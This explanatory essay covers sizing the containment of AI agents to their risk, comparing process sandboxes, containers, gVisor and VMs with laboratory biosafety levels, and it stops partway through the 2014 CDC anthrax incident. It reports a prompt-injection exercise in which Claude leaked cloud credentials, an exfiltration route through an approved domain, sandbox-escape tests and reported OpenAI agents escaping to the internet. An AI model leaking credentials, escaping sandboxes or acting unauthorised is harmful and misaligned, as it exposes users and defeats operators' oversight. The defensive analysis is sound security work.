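# Matching the Containment of AI Agents to Their Estimated Risk

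## What does it mean to match an agent's containment to its risk?

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps by using tools such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a browser or a database. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering, an agent uses the result of each action to choose the next, until it reaches its goal or a stopping condition. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, describes an agent as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding", the software that connects the model to its tools.

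In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) add to their definition the condition that a person checks the work far less often than the agent acts. This creates much of the danger. Someone can usually catch and correct a chatbot's false statement, but an agent that makes the same error in a bank account or a clinical workflow may take an action that is hard to reverse, and may repeat it before anyone looks.

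Containment means the limits that operators impose, from outside the model, on what an agent can reach or change. Operators usually run the agent's code in a sandbox, a restricted environment. They also control egress, the network traffic that leaves the sandbox.

*How we contain Claude across products*, from Claude's developer Anthropic, explains why the company puts containment ahead of other ways to keep an agent in check. Its coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked the user's permission before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. Users approved roughly 93% of the requests, and the more requests they saw, the less attention they paid to each. Training the model to behave well works better but leaves gaps. In one benchmark of prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads so that the agent will follow them, attackers succeeded against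 Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. Containment does not depend on the model's good behaviour. A password that never enters the sandbox cannot leak from it, whether through a careless user, an attacker or the model's own bad judgement.

Containment has two limits. First, as *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) points out, a sandbox works only if every relevant effect passes through it, so an agent whose commands run inside a sandbox but whose email tool runs outside can still send the wrong email. METR's *Isolation Levels*, the manual for a platform on which it tests AI models, states the second limit: "Isolation bounds where the agent can go, not what it does." An agent can do plenty of harm with access that it properly holds.

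### Likelihood and damage

In computer security, risk is a function of how likely an event is and how much harm it would do, according to NIST's glossary. Anthropic similarly divides an agent's risk into the likelihood of a failure and the blast radius, which is the most damage the agent could do with the access it has. The company says that better training and safeguards have steadily lowered the likelihood, while the blast radius has only grown. In mid-2025 Anthropic would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but a year later that access was routine.

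Considering only the likelihood of failure, or only the damage it would cause, is misleading. Suppose one agent botches one summary in ten, and each bad summary wastes £20 of somebody's time. Another agent botches one database migration in a thousand, and each ruined database costs £1 million. The summariser fails a hundred times as often, but its expected loss is £2 per summary, compared with £1,000 per migration. Multiplying likelihood by damage is only the simplest way to combine them. A firm that could not survive the loss of its database has good reason to give the damage more weight than multiplying does.

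An agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies. An agent that can only read a database poses much less risk than the same agent with permission to change live records. It is less clear whether a more skilled model raises or lowers the risk. Anthropic finds that more capable models make fewer obvious mistakes but are also better at reaching a goal by routes that nobody thought to forbid.

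A risk estimate is a judgement, made before or during a task, of how likely harm is and how large it would be. The estimator is the person, official body or program that makes that judgement.

### Four jobs for one model

An agent that summarises public documents needs to read files and write text, and little else. If a document contains a prompt injection and the agent runs in a closed sandbox, the worst result is a bad summary, which a reader can check against the originals.

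Fixing a bug in a code repository takes more access. The agent must edit files, run commands and tests, and often download software packages. The repository's history lets a developer undo a bad edit, but it doesn't protect the passwords on the developer's laptop, which an agent running there may be able to read and send out.

Migrating a production database means moving a company's live records to a new system or format. An agent doing this needs write access to records that must not be damaged, and the operator can't block that access without preventing the migration. The operator can rehearse the migration on a copy, keep a backup and withhold every other permission, but the agent could still damage the records through an ordinary mistake, even with no attacker involved.

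When evaluators test a model's hacking ability, they tell the agent to break into practice systems. The attacks are expected and the targets are worthless, so all the danger lies outside the sandbox. But the agent may be unusually good at escaping, and sometimes the test is meant to measure how good. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* that it increasingly runs evaluations of whether agents can escape.

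The same model could do all four jobs. It would be close to harmless in the first but could ruin a company in the third.

Risk is about as uneven in real use. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had Claude score 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) for risk on a scale from 1 to 10. Most scored low, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Routine checks of a computer system's health averaged 1.1, meeting reminders 1.7, fixes to live web applications 3.6 and retrieving patients' medical records 4.4. These scores probably understate the risk of jobs like the migration, because Claude saw each call by itself and could not follow a series of harmless-looking steps that are harmful together.

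### Why one tier for everything fails

An isolation tier is a named set of containment measures, and tiers are ranked by strength. The simplest policy would use one tier for every task.

If every agent is placed in the strongest tier, the summariser is barely affected, but the bug-fixer can no longer download packages and the migration cannot take place. Anthropic describes this trade-off in its own products. Code that Claude runs in the company's chat service sits in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, so it can do very little damage, but Claude's abilities are also very limited because it has no lasting workspace and cannot touch the user's files. Claude Code works on the user's own machine, with access to files, shell and network, because a coding agent without them is of limited use.

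If every job runs in the weakest tier, all of them get the exposure that only some need, including the hacking test. This may already be common practice. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a sandbox for coding agents, reports anecdotal evidence that most people who use such agents run them without a sandbox.

Under-containment is running a task in a weaker tier than its true risk calls for, and over-containment is running it in a stronger one. Matching containment to risk means trying to avoid both errors. In *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, the UK's AI Security Institute gives this as the purpose of the isolation layer in its own testing system.

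Not everyone divides containment into many levels. METR has only two, "strict" and "standard", and advises using strict for any test that can run that way. Most of its tasks run at strict unchanged. A strong default with a few exceptions would be enough if this were true everywhere, but METR's tasks are tests, which seldom need access to a live business system, and even some of these don't fit the strict level. Sessions for human testers cannot run at strict. A task that needs a graphics processor can, but it loses the hardened barrier between its sandbox and the host machine.

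The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies take a different approach, saying that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. This position is coherent, and it leaves the database migration to people. But organisations lose the work that agents could have done, and Anthropic argues that this loss grows as agents take on jobs that once needed a whole team. Anthropic sells agents and has an interest in that conclusion, though its own engineers already work with the kind of access that the agencies advise against.

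### Three things called tiers

People use "tier" and "level" for a model's capability, a task's risk and the strength of the isolation. Confusing these three leads people to assign agents the wrong containment.

A model tier ranks a model by what it can do, wherever it runs. AI developers set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. In April 2026, before any user had given Claude Mythos Preview a task, Anthropic judged the blast radius of the model itself too high for release.

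A task tier ranks a piece of work by what could go wrong. Syed and colleagues use four tiers, based on the consequences of failure. Healthcare and critical infrastructure are "critical" because the harm may be irreversible. Code deployment is "high", scheduling is "moderate", and drafting under human review is "low". *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) instead grades the agent together with its tools and setting, using three tiers. It also sorts agents into five levels of autonomy.

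An isolation tier ranks how strongly an agent is contained, so a high tier means more protection, whereas in the other two kinds of tier it means more danger. Isolation doesn't fall naturally into a single ranking, because a sandbox can be strong in one respect and open in another. The AI Security Institute classifies it along separate axes: which tools the model may use, how well the host machine is protected, and what the sandbox can reach over the network. At METR, a user can run a task at the "strict" tier and still give it full internet access, so the tier's name doesn't determine what the agent can reach.

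Matching an agent's containment to its risk means choosing an isolation tier based on both the model and the task. The AI Security Institute says that the sandbox must be more secure the more capable the model is and the higher the stakes of the test. If the tier depended only on the model, a powerful system summarising public reports would be tightly isolated, while a mediocre one with permission to overwrite customer records would face few restrictions. A weak model would get the same sandbox as one that can escape it if the tier depended only on the task.

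The right containment also depends on how much risk the operator will accept. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) cites Claude Code's permission modes, which range from approval of every action to full autonomy, as a way for one agent to work at different levels of trust. Two firms might reasonably choose different modes to fix the same bug. Nobody has a settled formula for matching containment to risk, and in January 2026 NIST was still asking the industry how threats vary with a model's capability, tools, deployment and use.

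### The decisions a tiered scheme has to make

Anyone designing a scheme has to decide what the tiers are, how to score a task, who scores it, and what happens when the score is wrong or changes.

The number of tiers is partly a matter of taste. METR uses two, while biology laboratories have four biosafety levels (BSLs), each a set of practices, equipment and facilities for work with biological agents such as viruses. Which protections each tier combines matters more than the number of tiers, because protection of the host machine and limits on network access can vary separately.

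Liu and colleagues assign an agent system to a tier by rating it from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including blast radius, reversibility and data sensitivity. A single 3 puts the system in the top tier, so good scores on the other dimensions cannot offset it. If the database migration is irreversible, for example, it goes in the top tier.

The estimator might be a manager, an engineer, an outside body or a piece of software. The AI Security Institute leaves the choice to senior responsible owners and technical leads, case by case. Anthropic's study of tool calls used a model as the scorer. The agent could also make a self-request, which is its own statement of which tier, or which exception to its tier, its task needs. The agent may know better than anyone what the work requires, but it is also what the containment is meant to restrict. On METR's platform, even a task's own files cannot grant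 internet access at the strict level. If they request it and the person running the test has not allowed any, the test does not start.

Risk scores also go out of date. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical procurement agent whose employer gives it broad access to email, contracts and financial systems but reviews those permissions only at the start. Other agents come to rely on it. When an attacker takes over a minor tool in its workflow, the attacker inherits all of that access and can approve payments without setting off an alert. Liu and colleagues propose that users reassess whenever an agent's capabilities, tools or setting change. *RATION* (2026) goes further and keeps a running total of risk while the agent works, checking each proposed action against limits for that task. METR instead favors caution by letting users raise a task's isolation above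 the level of its batch but not lower it.

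## What does each tier of isolation stop, and what does it cost?

The common isolation technologies differ mainly in how much of the host computer's kernel the agent's code can interact with. The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls memory, files and devices, which programs request through system calls. A flaw in how the kernel handles a call can let a program take over the whole machine, so a sandbox protects the host better if it keeps the agent's code away from the host's kernel.

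From weakest to strongest, the usual options are a process sandbox, a container, a container with a user-space kernel, and a virtual machine. Cutting off internet access is a separate measure that an operator can combine with any of the four.

### Process sandboxes

A process sandbox is a set of rules that the kernel enforces on one program, such as which folders it may read or change and whether it may use the network. Seatbelt on macOS and Landlock on Linux work this way. The agent stays on the developer's machine and uses the developer's tools.

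Process sandboxes have the least overhead of any kind of isolation. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents one that adds about 5 milliseconds to the start of each command, and reports that a container made with Docker, a popular container program, takes about 300 milliseconds to start. An agent may run dozens of commands a minute, so a developer would notice the difference. A process sandbox also needs no administrator rights and has no disk image to maintain.

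However, the agent's code still calls the host's kernel directly. Wang and Zheng trust the kernel and don't consider attacks on it, which is reasonable for a clumsy agent but not for one that is good at hacking. Their memory limits are also weaker than the kernel's own, which they recommend for code that deliberately tries to exhaust the machine's memory.

### Containers

A container gives a program its own file system and its own view of the network and of other running programs. From inside, it looks like a separate computer, but it shares the host's kernel.

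To measure the effects of this sharing, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, installed five sandbox products on one Linux server and tried to read 28 facts about the server from inside each. The product based on ordinary containers revealed ten, including the serial numbers of the disks. The three products based on virtual machines revealed one in total. The researchers also counted published security flaws over the 24 months to May 2026. The container engine had four, all of which could let code escape to the host. The Linux kernel had about 3,500, and a container is exposed to every one that an ordinary program can trigger.

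The main burden of using a container is therefore configuring it carefully and updating it promptly. In March 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, which tested whether models could break out of containers. Models told to break out often succeeded when the container had a common configuration mistake. No model solved the hardest cases, which AISI thought would take an experienced professional one or two hours, and every success relied on a publicly known flaw. A well-configured and fully patched container would probably have held these models. But larger models did better than smaller ones, and success rates rose when AISI gave a model more computing time, so this safety margin is shrinking.

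### Containers with a user-space kernel

gVisor is open-source software that puts a substitute kernel, called the Sentry, between the container and the host. The Sentry answers the program's system calls itself and passes none of them straight through. It makes only a small, fixed set of requests to the real kernel, so an attacker would normally have to break the Sentry first and then the host. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found three published flaws in gVisor over their 24 months, none of which let code out.

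gVisor's *Security Model* lists what this leaves open. The Sentry gives little protection against side channels, which are attacks that work out secrets from the behaviour of the hardware. It also does nothing for a vulnerable service that the agent can reach over the network, since an attacker who can use that service has no need to break out.

How much gVisor slows a program depends on the work. A 2021 post on gVisor's blog put the overhead of intercepting a system call at about 800 nanoseconds, compared with about 70 for an entire native call. Programs that make huge numbers of small requests, such as fast databases, slow down badly. Pure calculation does not slow down, according to gVisor's *Performance Guide*. Most agents slow down very little, because they spend their time waiting for the model. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare deployment in which gVisor added 2 to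 5 milliseconds to each new connection, while the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. Reading files became 20–40% slower, but this had no meaningful effect on the agents' response times.

Compatibility can be a bigger problem than speed. The Sentry implements only the common functions of Linux, so some programs will not run.

### Virtual machines

A virtual machine (VM) runs its own kernel on simulated hardware. An agent that takes over this guest kernel still has to break the software that simulates the hardware before it can reach the host. A microVM is a VM stripped down to start quickly. Wang and Zheng put the start-up time of Firecracker, a widely used microVM engine, at about 100 milliseconds, less than their figure for Docker. *Tracekit Box* (2026), a system for running agents, can therefore give every job a fresh VM.

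The main drawbacks of a VM are missing features and extra upkeep. *Steerability via constraints* (2026) describes a sandbox for coding agents that uses a VM for full isolation but falls back on containers for jobs that need a graphics processor, because connecting one to a VM was too much trouble. VMs also reserve a fixed share of a machine's resources, so a machine can run fewer VMs than containers.

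Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the makers of isolation engines usually released a fix on the day they announced a flaw. But sandbox products bundle a particular version of an engine and may not update it for a long time. One product's default was a version of Firecracker that it had adopted 399 days earlier. A task that an organisation assigns to its "VM tier" may therefore run on an engine version that is more than a year old.

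Some developers won't accept the inconvenience of a sandbox. *SideKernel* reports that most users of coding agents go without one, based on an informal survey of 68 users recruited partly through the author's contacts. Fewer than 40% of them used a sandbox. Complaints about sandboxes included setting up the environment and sharing files with it.

A VM is not necessarily stronger than gVisor. gVisor's developers argue that virtualisation hardware doesn't by itself make a system more secure, because the software around it can have flaws too. They have an interest in saying so, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov's measurements partly support them. Out of 14 kernel features that past attacks had used, code inside gVisor could reach 5, compared with 7, 11 and 12 for the three VM products and 11 for the ordinary container. This count doesn't show whether the code could exploit those features, and it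 leaves out the extra barrier of a VM's guest kernel. Still, two VM engines, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor, had flaws published in 2026 that could let code out. A third engine had no published flaws, which Andronchik and Lokhmakov take as a sign that nobody has looked. They decline to rank the five products overall.

### No live internet

*SideKernel* distinguishes two boundaries around a sandbox. The host boundary protects the developer's machine. The network boundary protects the data inside the sandbox from theft and protects everyone else from the agent. A VM with open internet access has a strong host boundary but no network boundary.

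An agent cut off from the network can still use whatever information the operator has put in the sandbox. AISI ran an agent in a sandbox with no outside connections except to language models, and asked it to learn what it could about its surroundings. The agent identified the institute by name, inferred the full name of the person running it, and mapped part of the institute's cloud systems. This information could not easily have left the sandbox, but it would help an agent that later found a way out.

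A closed network removes many of the agent's abilities, including software downloads and web searches. According to METR's *hardening high risk evals*, web search that runs on the model provider's servers needs its own exception at the "strict" level, separate from the one for internet access. Blocking the sandbox's network connection wouldn't stop this kind of search, which is easy to overlook because it happens outside the sandbox.

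### Files, network, credentials and persistence

These technologies mostly determine how well the host is protected. AISI's sandboxing toolkit includes Docker containers for simple tests and VMs for high-risk ones, but that choice covers only one of the institute's separate axes of isolation. A stronger VM also does not strengthen the boundaries between an agent and its user or between one agent and another, which are two of the five listed in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026).

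Besides the barrier around the host, four settings matter most to an operator choosing a tier. Each can be strict or loose independently of the others.

Isolation can limit an agent's access to files without blocking it entirely. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, lets users share a folder as read-only, as readable and writable, or as writable with deletion forbidden. Wang and Zheng's sandbox can hold back an agent's changes until somebody accepts or discards them.

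An agent can have no network access, access to a list of approved addresses, or access to the whole internet. METR's *sandbox network isolation* describes a strict version of the list, in which users must name each host exactly and cannot approve a group of related addresses at once.

Credentials are the passwords and keys that give access to other systems. According to Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026), an agent with too many permissions "still holds every key it was handed" inside a container or microVM. *Tracekit Box* gives the agent a placeholder instead. When the agent sends a request to an approved address, a program outside the VM swaps in the real key and removes it from any reply. The agent never sees the key, so it can't leak it, but it can still misuse the access the key provides.

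Persistence is what survives from one session to the next. If the operator wipes the sandbox after every job, that removes anything an attacker planted there, but also the agent's useful work and memory. Anthropic warns that agents are keeping more between sessions, and that an injected instruction in a memory file takes effect again every time the agent starts.

The table gives one reasonable setting for each of the four example jobs.

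| Job | Files | Network | Credentials | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise public documents | Read-only copies | None | None | None |
| Fix a bug | Can change one repository | Approved package sites | Placeholders only | Repository only |
| Migrate a database | Migration scripts; backup out of reach | The old and new databases | Write access that expires after the job | Changes are permanent |
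| Test hacking ability | Practice targets | Practice network only | Fakes made for the test | None; logs kept outside |

The migration is tightly restricted in three columns but is still the most dangerous job for the company. Moving it from a container to a VM would barely help, because it needs access to the records it could ruin. gVisor's *Performance Guide* makes a similar point about sandboxing a trusted database, where an attacker doesn't need to break out because the users' data is already inside. The strength of the outer barrier matters far more for the hacking test, where all the danger lies outside the sandbox.

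### Three products from one company

According to Anthropic's May 2026 account of its own products, for example, its chat service claude.ai runs code in a temporary container that uses gVisor. The container is meant to protect Anthropic's systems and keep customers apart from one another, and users don't have to approve anything.

For Claude Code, Anthropic first relied on permission prompts because developers can read a shell command and judge what it will do. When users stopped paying attention to the prompts, the company added a process sandbox. A sandboxed agent can read files and change those in its workspace, but it has no network access by default. Permission prompts fell by 84%. Stronger isolation usually makes a product less convenient, but here it made the product more convenient because the agent could do most of its work inside the sandbox without asking.

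Letting an agent read files widely also puts credentials at risk. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt with a hidden instruction to send out the employee's cloud credentials. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic's other safeguards relied on the user's typed instructions reflecting what the user wanted. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have stopped this, by blocking the outgoing request or keeping the credentials where the agent couldn't read them.

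Cowork also runs on the user's own computer, but its typical user is an office worker who may not understand shell commands. Anthropic therefore put the first version inside a full VM that could access only the folders shared with it, and no part of the system could grant an exception.

Claude Code works directly with source code and a shell on the developer's machine, so danger alone would be a strong reason to run it in the VM. Anthropic expected its users to notice and stop a mistake, so it gave Claude Code the lighter sandbox. The company advises matching the strength of isolation to the user's ability to oversee the agent. This is sensible up to a point, but the approval figures suggest that users who can judge a command often don't, so expertise is a weaker reason to relax isolation than it seems.

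If the VM failed to start, Cowork stopped working altogether. Anthropic therefore moved the agent's main program outside the VM, where it could still talk to the user and help to fix the fault. Only the code that the agent runs stayed inside. Anthropic also moved out the local connectors, small programs that link the agent to other software, partly because some of them had to work with databases on the host. Anthropic says that moving the main program reduced security only slightly. The connectors, however, are now as trusted as any other program that the user installs, and administrators have to decide which ones to allow.

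Companies' security teams had a different complaint, that the VM isolating Cowork's agent also blocks their monitoring. Many firms run endpoint detection software, which checks each computer for signs of an attack, but it registers the VM as a single process and can't inspect the activity inside. Administrators can collect logs from the VM afterwards, but Anthropic accepts that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

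### What an allowed domain allows

Cowork must contact Anthropic's servers to function, so their address was on its list of approved domains. Anthropic had thought of this list as a filter on where data could go. Then an outsider reported that a malicious document could cause files from a user's workspace to be sent to a stranger's Anthropic account. The sandbox, which Anthropic said "worked perfectly," did not stop this because the traffic went only to the approved address.

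Anthropic now treats approving a domain as granting every function the domain offers. If the bug-fixing agent's operator approves a code-hosting site so that the agent can download a library, the agent may also be able to publish the company's source code there. METR's rule about naming hosts exactly would not prevent this, because the agent would be using the host the operator approved.

The remedy is to check what each request does as well as where it goes. Anthropic's proxy, the program that relays Cowork's traffic, now accepts only requests that carry the session's own token. Wang and Zheng's sandbox can allow particular kinds of request to particular pages, but most web traffic is encrypted, so a proxy has to decrypt it first. *Steerability via constraints* deliberately leaves traffic encrypted, so its filter can check less but never handles the contents.

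Anthropic also reports that the established components, including gVisor and the VM software, had been dependable, and that the failure in this incident was in a proxy it had written itself. A tier that combines a well-tested VM with a new, custom network filter may therefore be only as strong as the filter.

### Can a sandbox hold a capable model?

In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes the security firm Trail of Bits as saying "It won't work", because an ordinary VM exposes too much to hold a modern agent with hacking skills. Matthew Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, weighs other people's arguments in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* He begins with that year's incidents, including the OpenAI agents' escape to the open internet from an environment with a single permitted way out and their later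 break-in at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. After these incidents, an organisation that tests the strongest models can't rely on good configuration and quick patching alone, which AISI's March results had suggested might be enough.

The usual advice is not to depend on a single barrier, and *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) offers some evidence for it. The researchers gave Claude models routine tasks in sandboxes that they had deliberately weakened, and placed something useful outside. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. Describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, giving it a way to report weaknesses, and having a separate system check its actions cut that rate by up to 96%. The scenarios were designed to be tempting, so the rates are weak evidence about everyday use, and Anthropic was testing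 its own models. But the tasks were ordinary, so an agent may reach outside its sandbox in jobs other than hacking tests.

Extra layers help most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose an agent can get past each of two barriers one time in 100. If the failures are independent, it gets past both one time in 10,000. But if both barriers depend on the same kernel, one flaw may open both, in which case the second adds almost nothing. AISI ran its escape tests in containers inside a hardened VM, so that an agent that broke out of its container would still face a different kind of barrier.

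Monitoring is the other half of the reply, but it works only if somebody acts on what they see. Green writes that an OpenAI team noticed an agent's unauthorised activity in late May, but that the company did nothing until early July. Monitoring also conflicts with isolation, as Cowork's customers found. Schneier's objection that a VM alone is too little seems right for the hacking test. That tier also needs machines with nothing valuable nearby, logs that the agent cannot alter, and a person with the authority to stop the run.

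## What can biosafety levels teach, and where does the comparison fail?

Biologists assigned experiments to tiers of containment long before AI agents existed. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued its first guidelines on genetic engineering nearly 50 years ago and has begun to reform them (NIH, 2025). Laboratories now use four biosafety levels, and official inquiries have examined cases in which dangerous material ended up in a laboratory at the wrong level.

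### Organisms and levels

BSL-1 is an ordinary laboratory with hygiene rules, for organisms that don't make healthy adults ill, such as the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*. BSL-2 is for organisms that cause disease but seldom spread through the air of a laboratory, such as *Salmonella*. The laboratory restricts entry, and staff wear protective clothing. For any work that might create a spray, they use a safety cabinet, a ventilated enclosure that keeps the air around the sample away from them.

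BSL-3 is for organisms that can cause serious disease when people breathe them in, such as the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. Two sets of self-closing doors separate the laboratory from the corridor, and air flows into the room and does not recirculate. BSL-4 is for organisms that often kill and have few treatments, such as the Ebola virus. The laboratory is in a separate building or an isolated zone, and staff change clothes on the way in and shower on the way out. They handle the organisms in sealed cabinets or wear air-supplied suits.

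Each biosafety level keeps the measures of the one below and adds more. This works because every measure is meant to stop the organism from reaching people. Isolation tiers for AI agents don't build on each other as neatly, because the host and network boundaries serve different purposes.

A risk group ranks an organism by how serious a disease it causes and whether doctors can prevent or treat it, while a biosafety level applies to a piece of work. There are four of each, but their numbers do not always match. According to St. Olaf College's *Risk Groups*, the levels "correlate with but do not equate to" risk groups. For AI agents, a ranking of models by capability corresponds to a risk group, and an isolation tier corresponds to a biosafety level.

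HIV is in risk group 3, for example, but laboratories test patients' blood for it at BSL-2. Producing the virus in large volumes calls for BSL-3. The World Health Organization (WHO) likewise notes that people do rapid COVID-19 tests outside laboratories, while scientists who grow the live virus need much stronger containment.

WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020) has a fuller example, with an unnamed organism that spreads through the air, infects people at a low dose and responds to treatment.

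| Procedure | Risk without precautions | Precautions | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic test on inactivated sputum | Very low | Basic | Very low |
| Examining sputum under a microscope | Low | Basic | Very low |
| Growing the organism on solid media to test antibiotics | Medium | Basic, plus respirators | Low |
| Growing less than 50 ml to identify the strain | High | Basic, plus a safety cabinet | Low to medium |
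| Growing more than 10 litres to infect animals through the air | High | Basic, plus both | Medium |

The organism is the same in every row, yet the initial risk runs from very low to high. The last column shows that stronger precautions don't bring every job down to the same risk. The ten-litre culture is still at medium after the laboratory has added both a cabinet and respirators. WHO tells laboratories to settle who has the authority to decide whether that remaining risk is acceptable. An operator who puts a hacking test in the strongest tier also has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because the tier alone doesn't make the test safe.

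### Assessing the experiment

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and NIH publish the main US biosafety manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*. It is advisory, though its editors recognise that some people use it as regulation. Its core principle is "protocol-driven risk assessment", which means assessing risk starting from the written plan for a particular experiment. The editors say no single document could cover every combination of risks and precautions.

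Jeff Potts, an NIH biosafety official, presents the assessment as a cycle of six steps in slides that share the manual's title. The laboratory identifies the hazards of the organism and then the hazards of the procedure. It then chooses a biosafety level and any extra precautions. A biosafety professional, an expert or a committee reviews that choice before work starts. The laboratory keeps checking staff skills and the condition of the equipment, and regularly revisits the whole assessment. The organism therefore determines only a provisional biosafety level, which the procedure can raise or lower.

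*Biological Risk Assessment*, a chapter from an earlier edition of the manual, says that a laboratory without enough information to judge a risk clearly should consider extra safeguards until more data arrive. Underestimating a risk is more likely to hurt someone than overestimating it, which mostly wastes money and effort. This rule is milder than "use the highest level when in doubt", and the extra safeguards are meant to be temporary.

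WHO advises similar caution with samples from an outbreak of an unknown disease. Staff should handle all of them as potentially infectious while they ask about the patient, the pattern of deaths and where the sample came from. An operator who adopts a new model, or connects an agent to a third-party tool, could likewise start in a stronger tier and name the evidence that would justify a weaker one, since temporary precautions otherwise tend to become permanent.

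### Why WHO moved away from fixed levels

Earlier editions of WHO's manual classified organisms by risk group and laboratories by biosafety level. In the 2020 edition, WHO concluded that this had led people to believe that an organism's risk group directly determined the laboratory's biosafety level. But the risk also depends on the procedure and the competence of the people doing it. A review of recent laboratory infections found that human factors, rather than equipment failures, caused most of them.

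Cost was another reason. WHO writes for countries with very different resources, including some where laboratories lack reliable electricity. A laboratory that builds an expensive high-level facility because of an organism's name may have no money left for training, or may be unable to maintain the building.

The 2020 edition therefore asks laboratories to rate the likelihood of an accident as unlikely, possible or likely, and its consequences as negligible, moderate or severe. An accident that is possible and would be moderate makes the risk medium, for instance, while one that is possible and would be severe makes it high. The laboratory then chooses from three sets of measures:

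- **Core requirements** apply to all work and are enough for most clinical and diagnostic laboratories. They include training, good technique, basic equipment and waste disposal.
- **Heightened control measures** are additions for medium and high risks. Each has to address the specific source of the risk, so a procedure that creates a fine spray needs equipment that captures it.
- **Maximum containment measures** are for a very small amount of work whose failure could be catastrophic, such as experiments on a disease that no longer exists in the wild.

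The middle category is the most useful for AI agents. If a bug-fixing agent might leak passwords, the right added precaution is keeping the passwords out of its sandbox, not using a stronger virtual machine. WHO also warns that precautions can add risks of their own. For example, layers of protective clothing can make a worker clumsy. Claude Code's permission prompts had a similar side effect, as users grew tired of them.

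The flexible approach is weak because it depends on the people doing the assessment. WHO accepts that two laboratories may reach quite different results, partly because they have different resources, and it lets each organisation set its own acceptable risk within national law. That gives a laboratory short of money a reason to call more risk acceptable. WHO says that "resources must be made available or work should not proceed", but it cannot enforce this rule. A fixed level is cruder, but it is easier to inspect and harder to negotiate down. The best compromise for agents is probably a few fixed tiers that serve as minimums, with extra measures chosen for each job.

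### Who decides, and what NIH is changing

The NIH Guidelines apply to institutions that receive NIH support and work with recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA. The scientist in charge of a project first determines its containment level, and an institutional biosafety committee reviews that decision. According to the University of Alabama's *Project Registration*, the lead scientist there assesses the whole project. The university's biosafety officer then checks the risk group and containment level, inspects the laboratory, and reviews every researcher's experience and training. The committee includes local people who aren't scientists. At Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL), the committee reviews staff expertise and facilities as well as the containment level.

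The scientist understands the procedure best but also wants the experiment to go ahead, so this division of labour uses the scientist's knowledge without relying on it entirely. The Guidelines are stricter about relaxing containment, and a committee cannot lower any project's containment level without NIH's approval. METR has a similar rule against lowering a task's isolation.

NIH launched its reform on 9 September 2025. According to its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, NIH released a draft policy on 19 August 2026 and took comments until 19 October. The draft will replace the Guidelines once NIH makes it final, so most of the changes are still proposals. An earlier rule already requires institutions to publish the minutes of all biosafety committee meetings held since 1 June 2025.

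The draft policy would extend the current rules beyond genetic engineering to toxins and natural organisms that cause human disease (NIH, 2026). This would close an odd gap, because a pathogen's danger doesn't depend on whether anyone has modified it.

The draft would also change who approves research. At present, the full committee must approve research that needs its review. Under the draft, one member or a small group could approve certain kinds of experiment, including those with natural organisms in risk group 2 or with well-understood cell lines. Committees could lower containment for risk group 2 without NIH's approval. NIH would still decide the first request to lower it for an organism in risk group 3 or 4, but a committee could approve later work that relied on that decision.

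Institutions would report fewer minor accidents to NIH. For instance, they usually wouldn't report a bite or scratch from an animal in low-level containment. In return, they would have to post every incident report on a public website, whereas today an outsider has to request the reports that NIH holds.

A company with thousands of agent tasks could copy most of this. A single engineer could approve one more document summariser, while someone outside the requesting team would review any request to give a hacking test more network access. Reusing old approvals is riskier for agents than for organisms, because the model or its tools may have changed since the first decision.

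Some biological research is prohibited rather than assigned a biosafety level. US policy now prohibits two categories, including "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which could make a pathogen more harmful. NIH has kept projects that may fit this description paused while it prepares its own requirements. A tiered scheme for agents also needs the option of refusing a task. Without it, the most an operator can do with a task, however dangerous, is run it in the top tier.

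### Anthrax in Atlanta, 2014

In June 2014, a CDC laboratory in Atlanta that prepares for bioterrorism was testing a faster way to identify anthrax. The CDC published the results of its internal inquiry on 11 July (CDC, 2014).

On 5 June a scientist working at BSL-3 treated samples of eight dangerous bacteria, including anthrax, with chemicals meant to kill them. The method came from another CDC laboratory, which had used it on *Brucella*. Unlike *Brucella*, anthrax forms spores, which are much harder to kill, but the scientist assumed the method would work on both. The scientist put some of each sample on a plate to see whether anything would grow. The other laboratory had advised waiting 48 hours, but after a misunderstanding the scientist waited 24, saw no growth, and began moving the samples to BSL-2 laboratories.

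On 13 June, a colleague found anthrax growing on a plate. The scientist had planned to destroy the plates after 24 hours, in which case CDC would never have known. But the door of the sterilising machine had been hard to open, so the plates went back into the incubator for another week.

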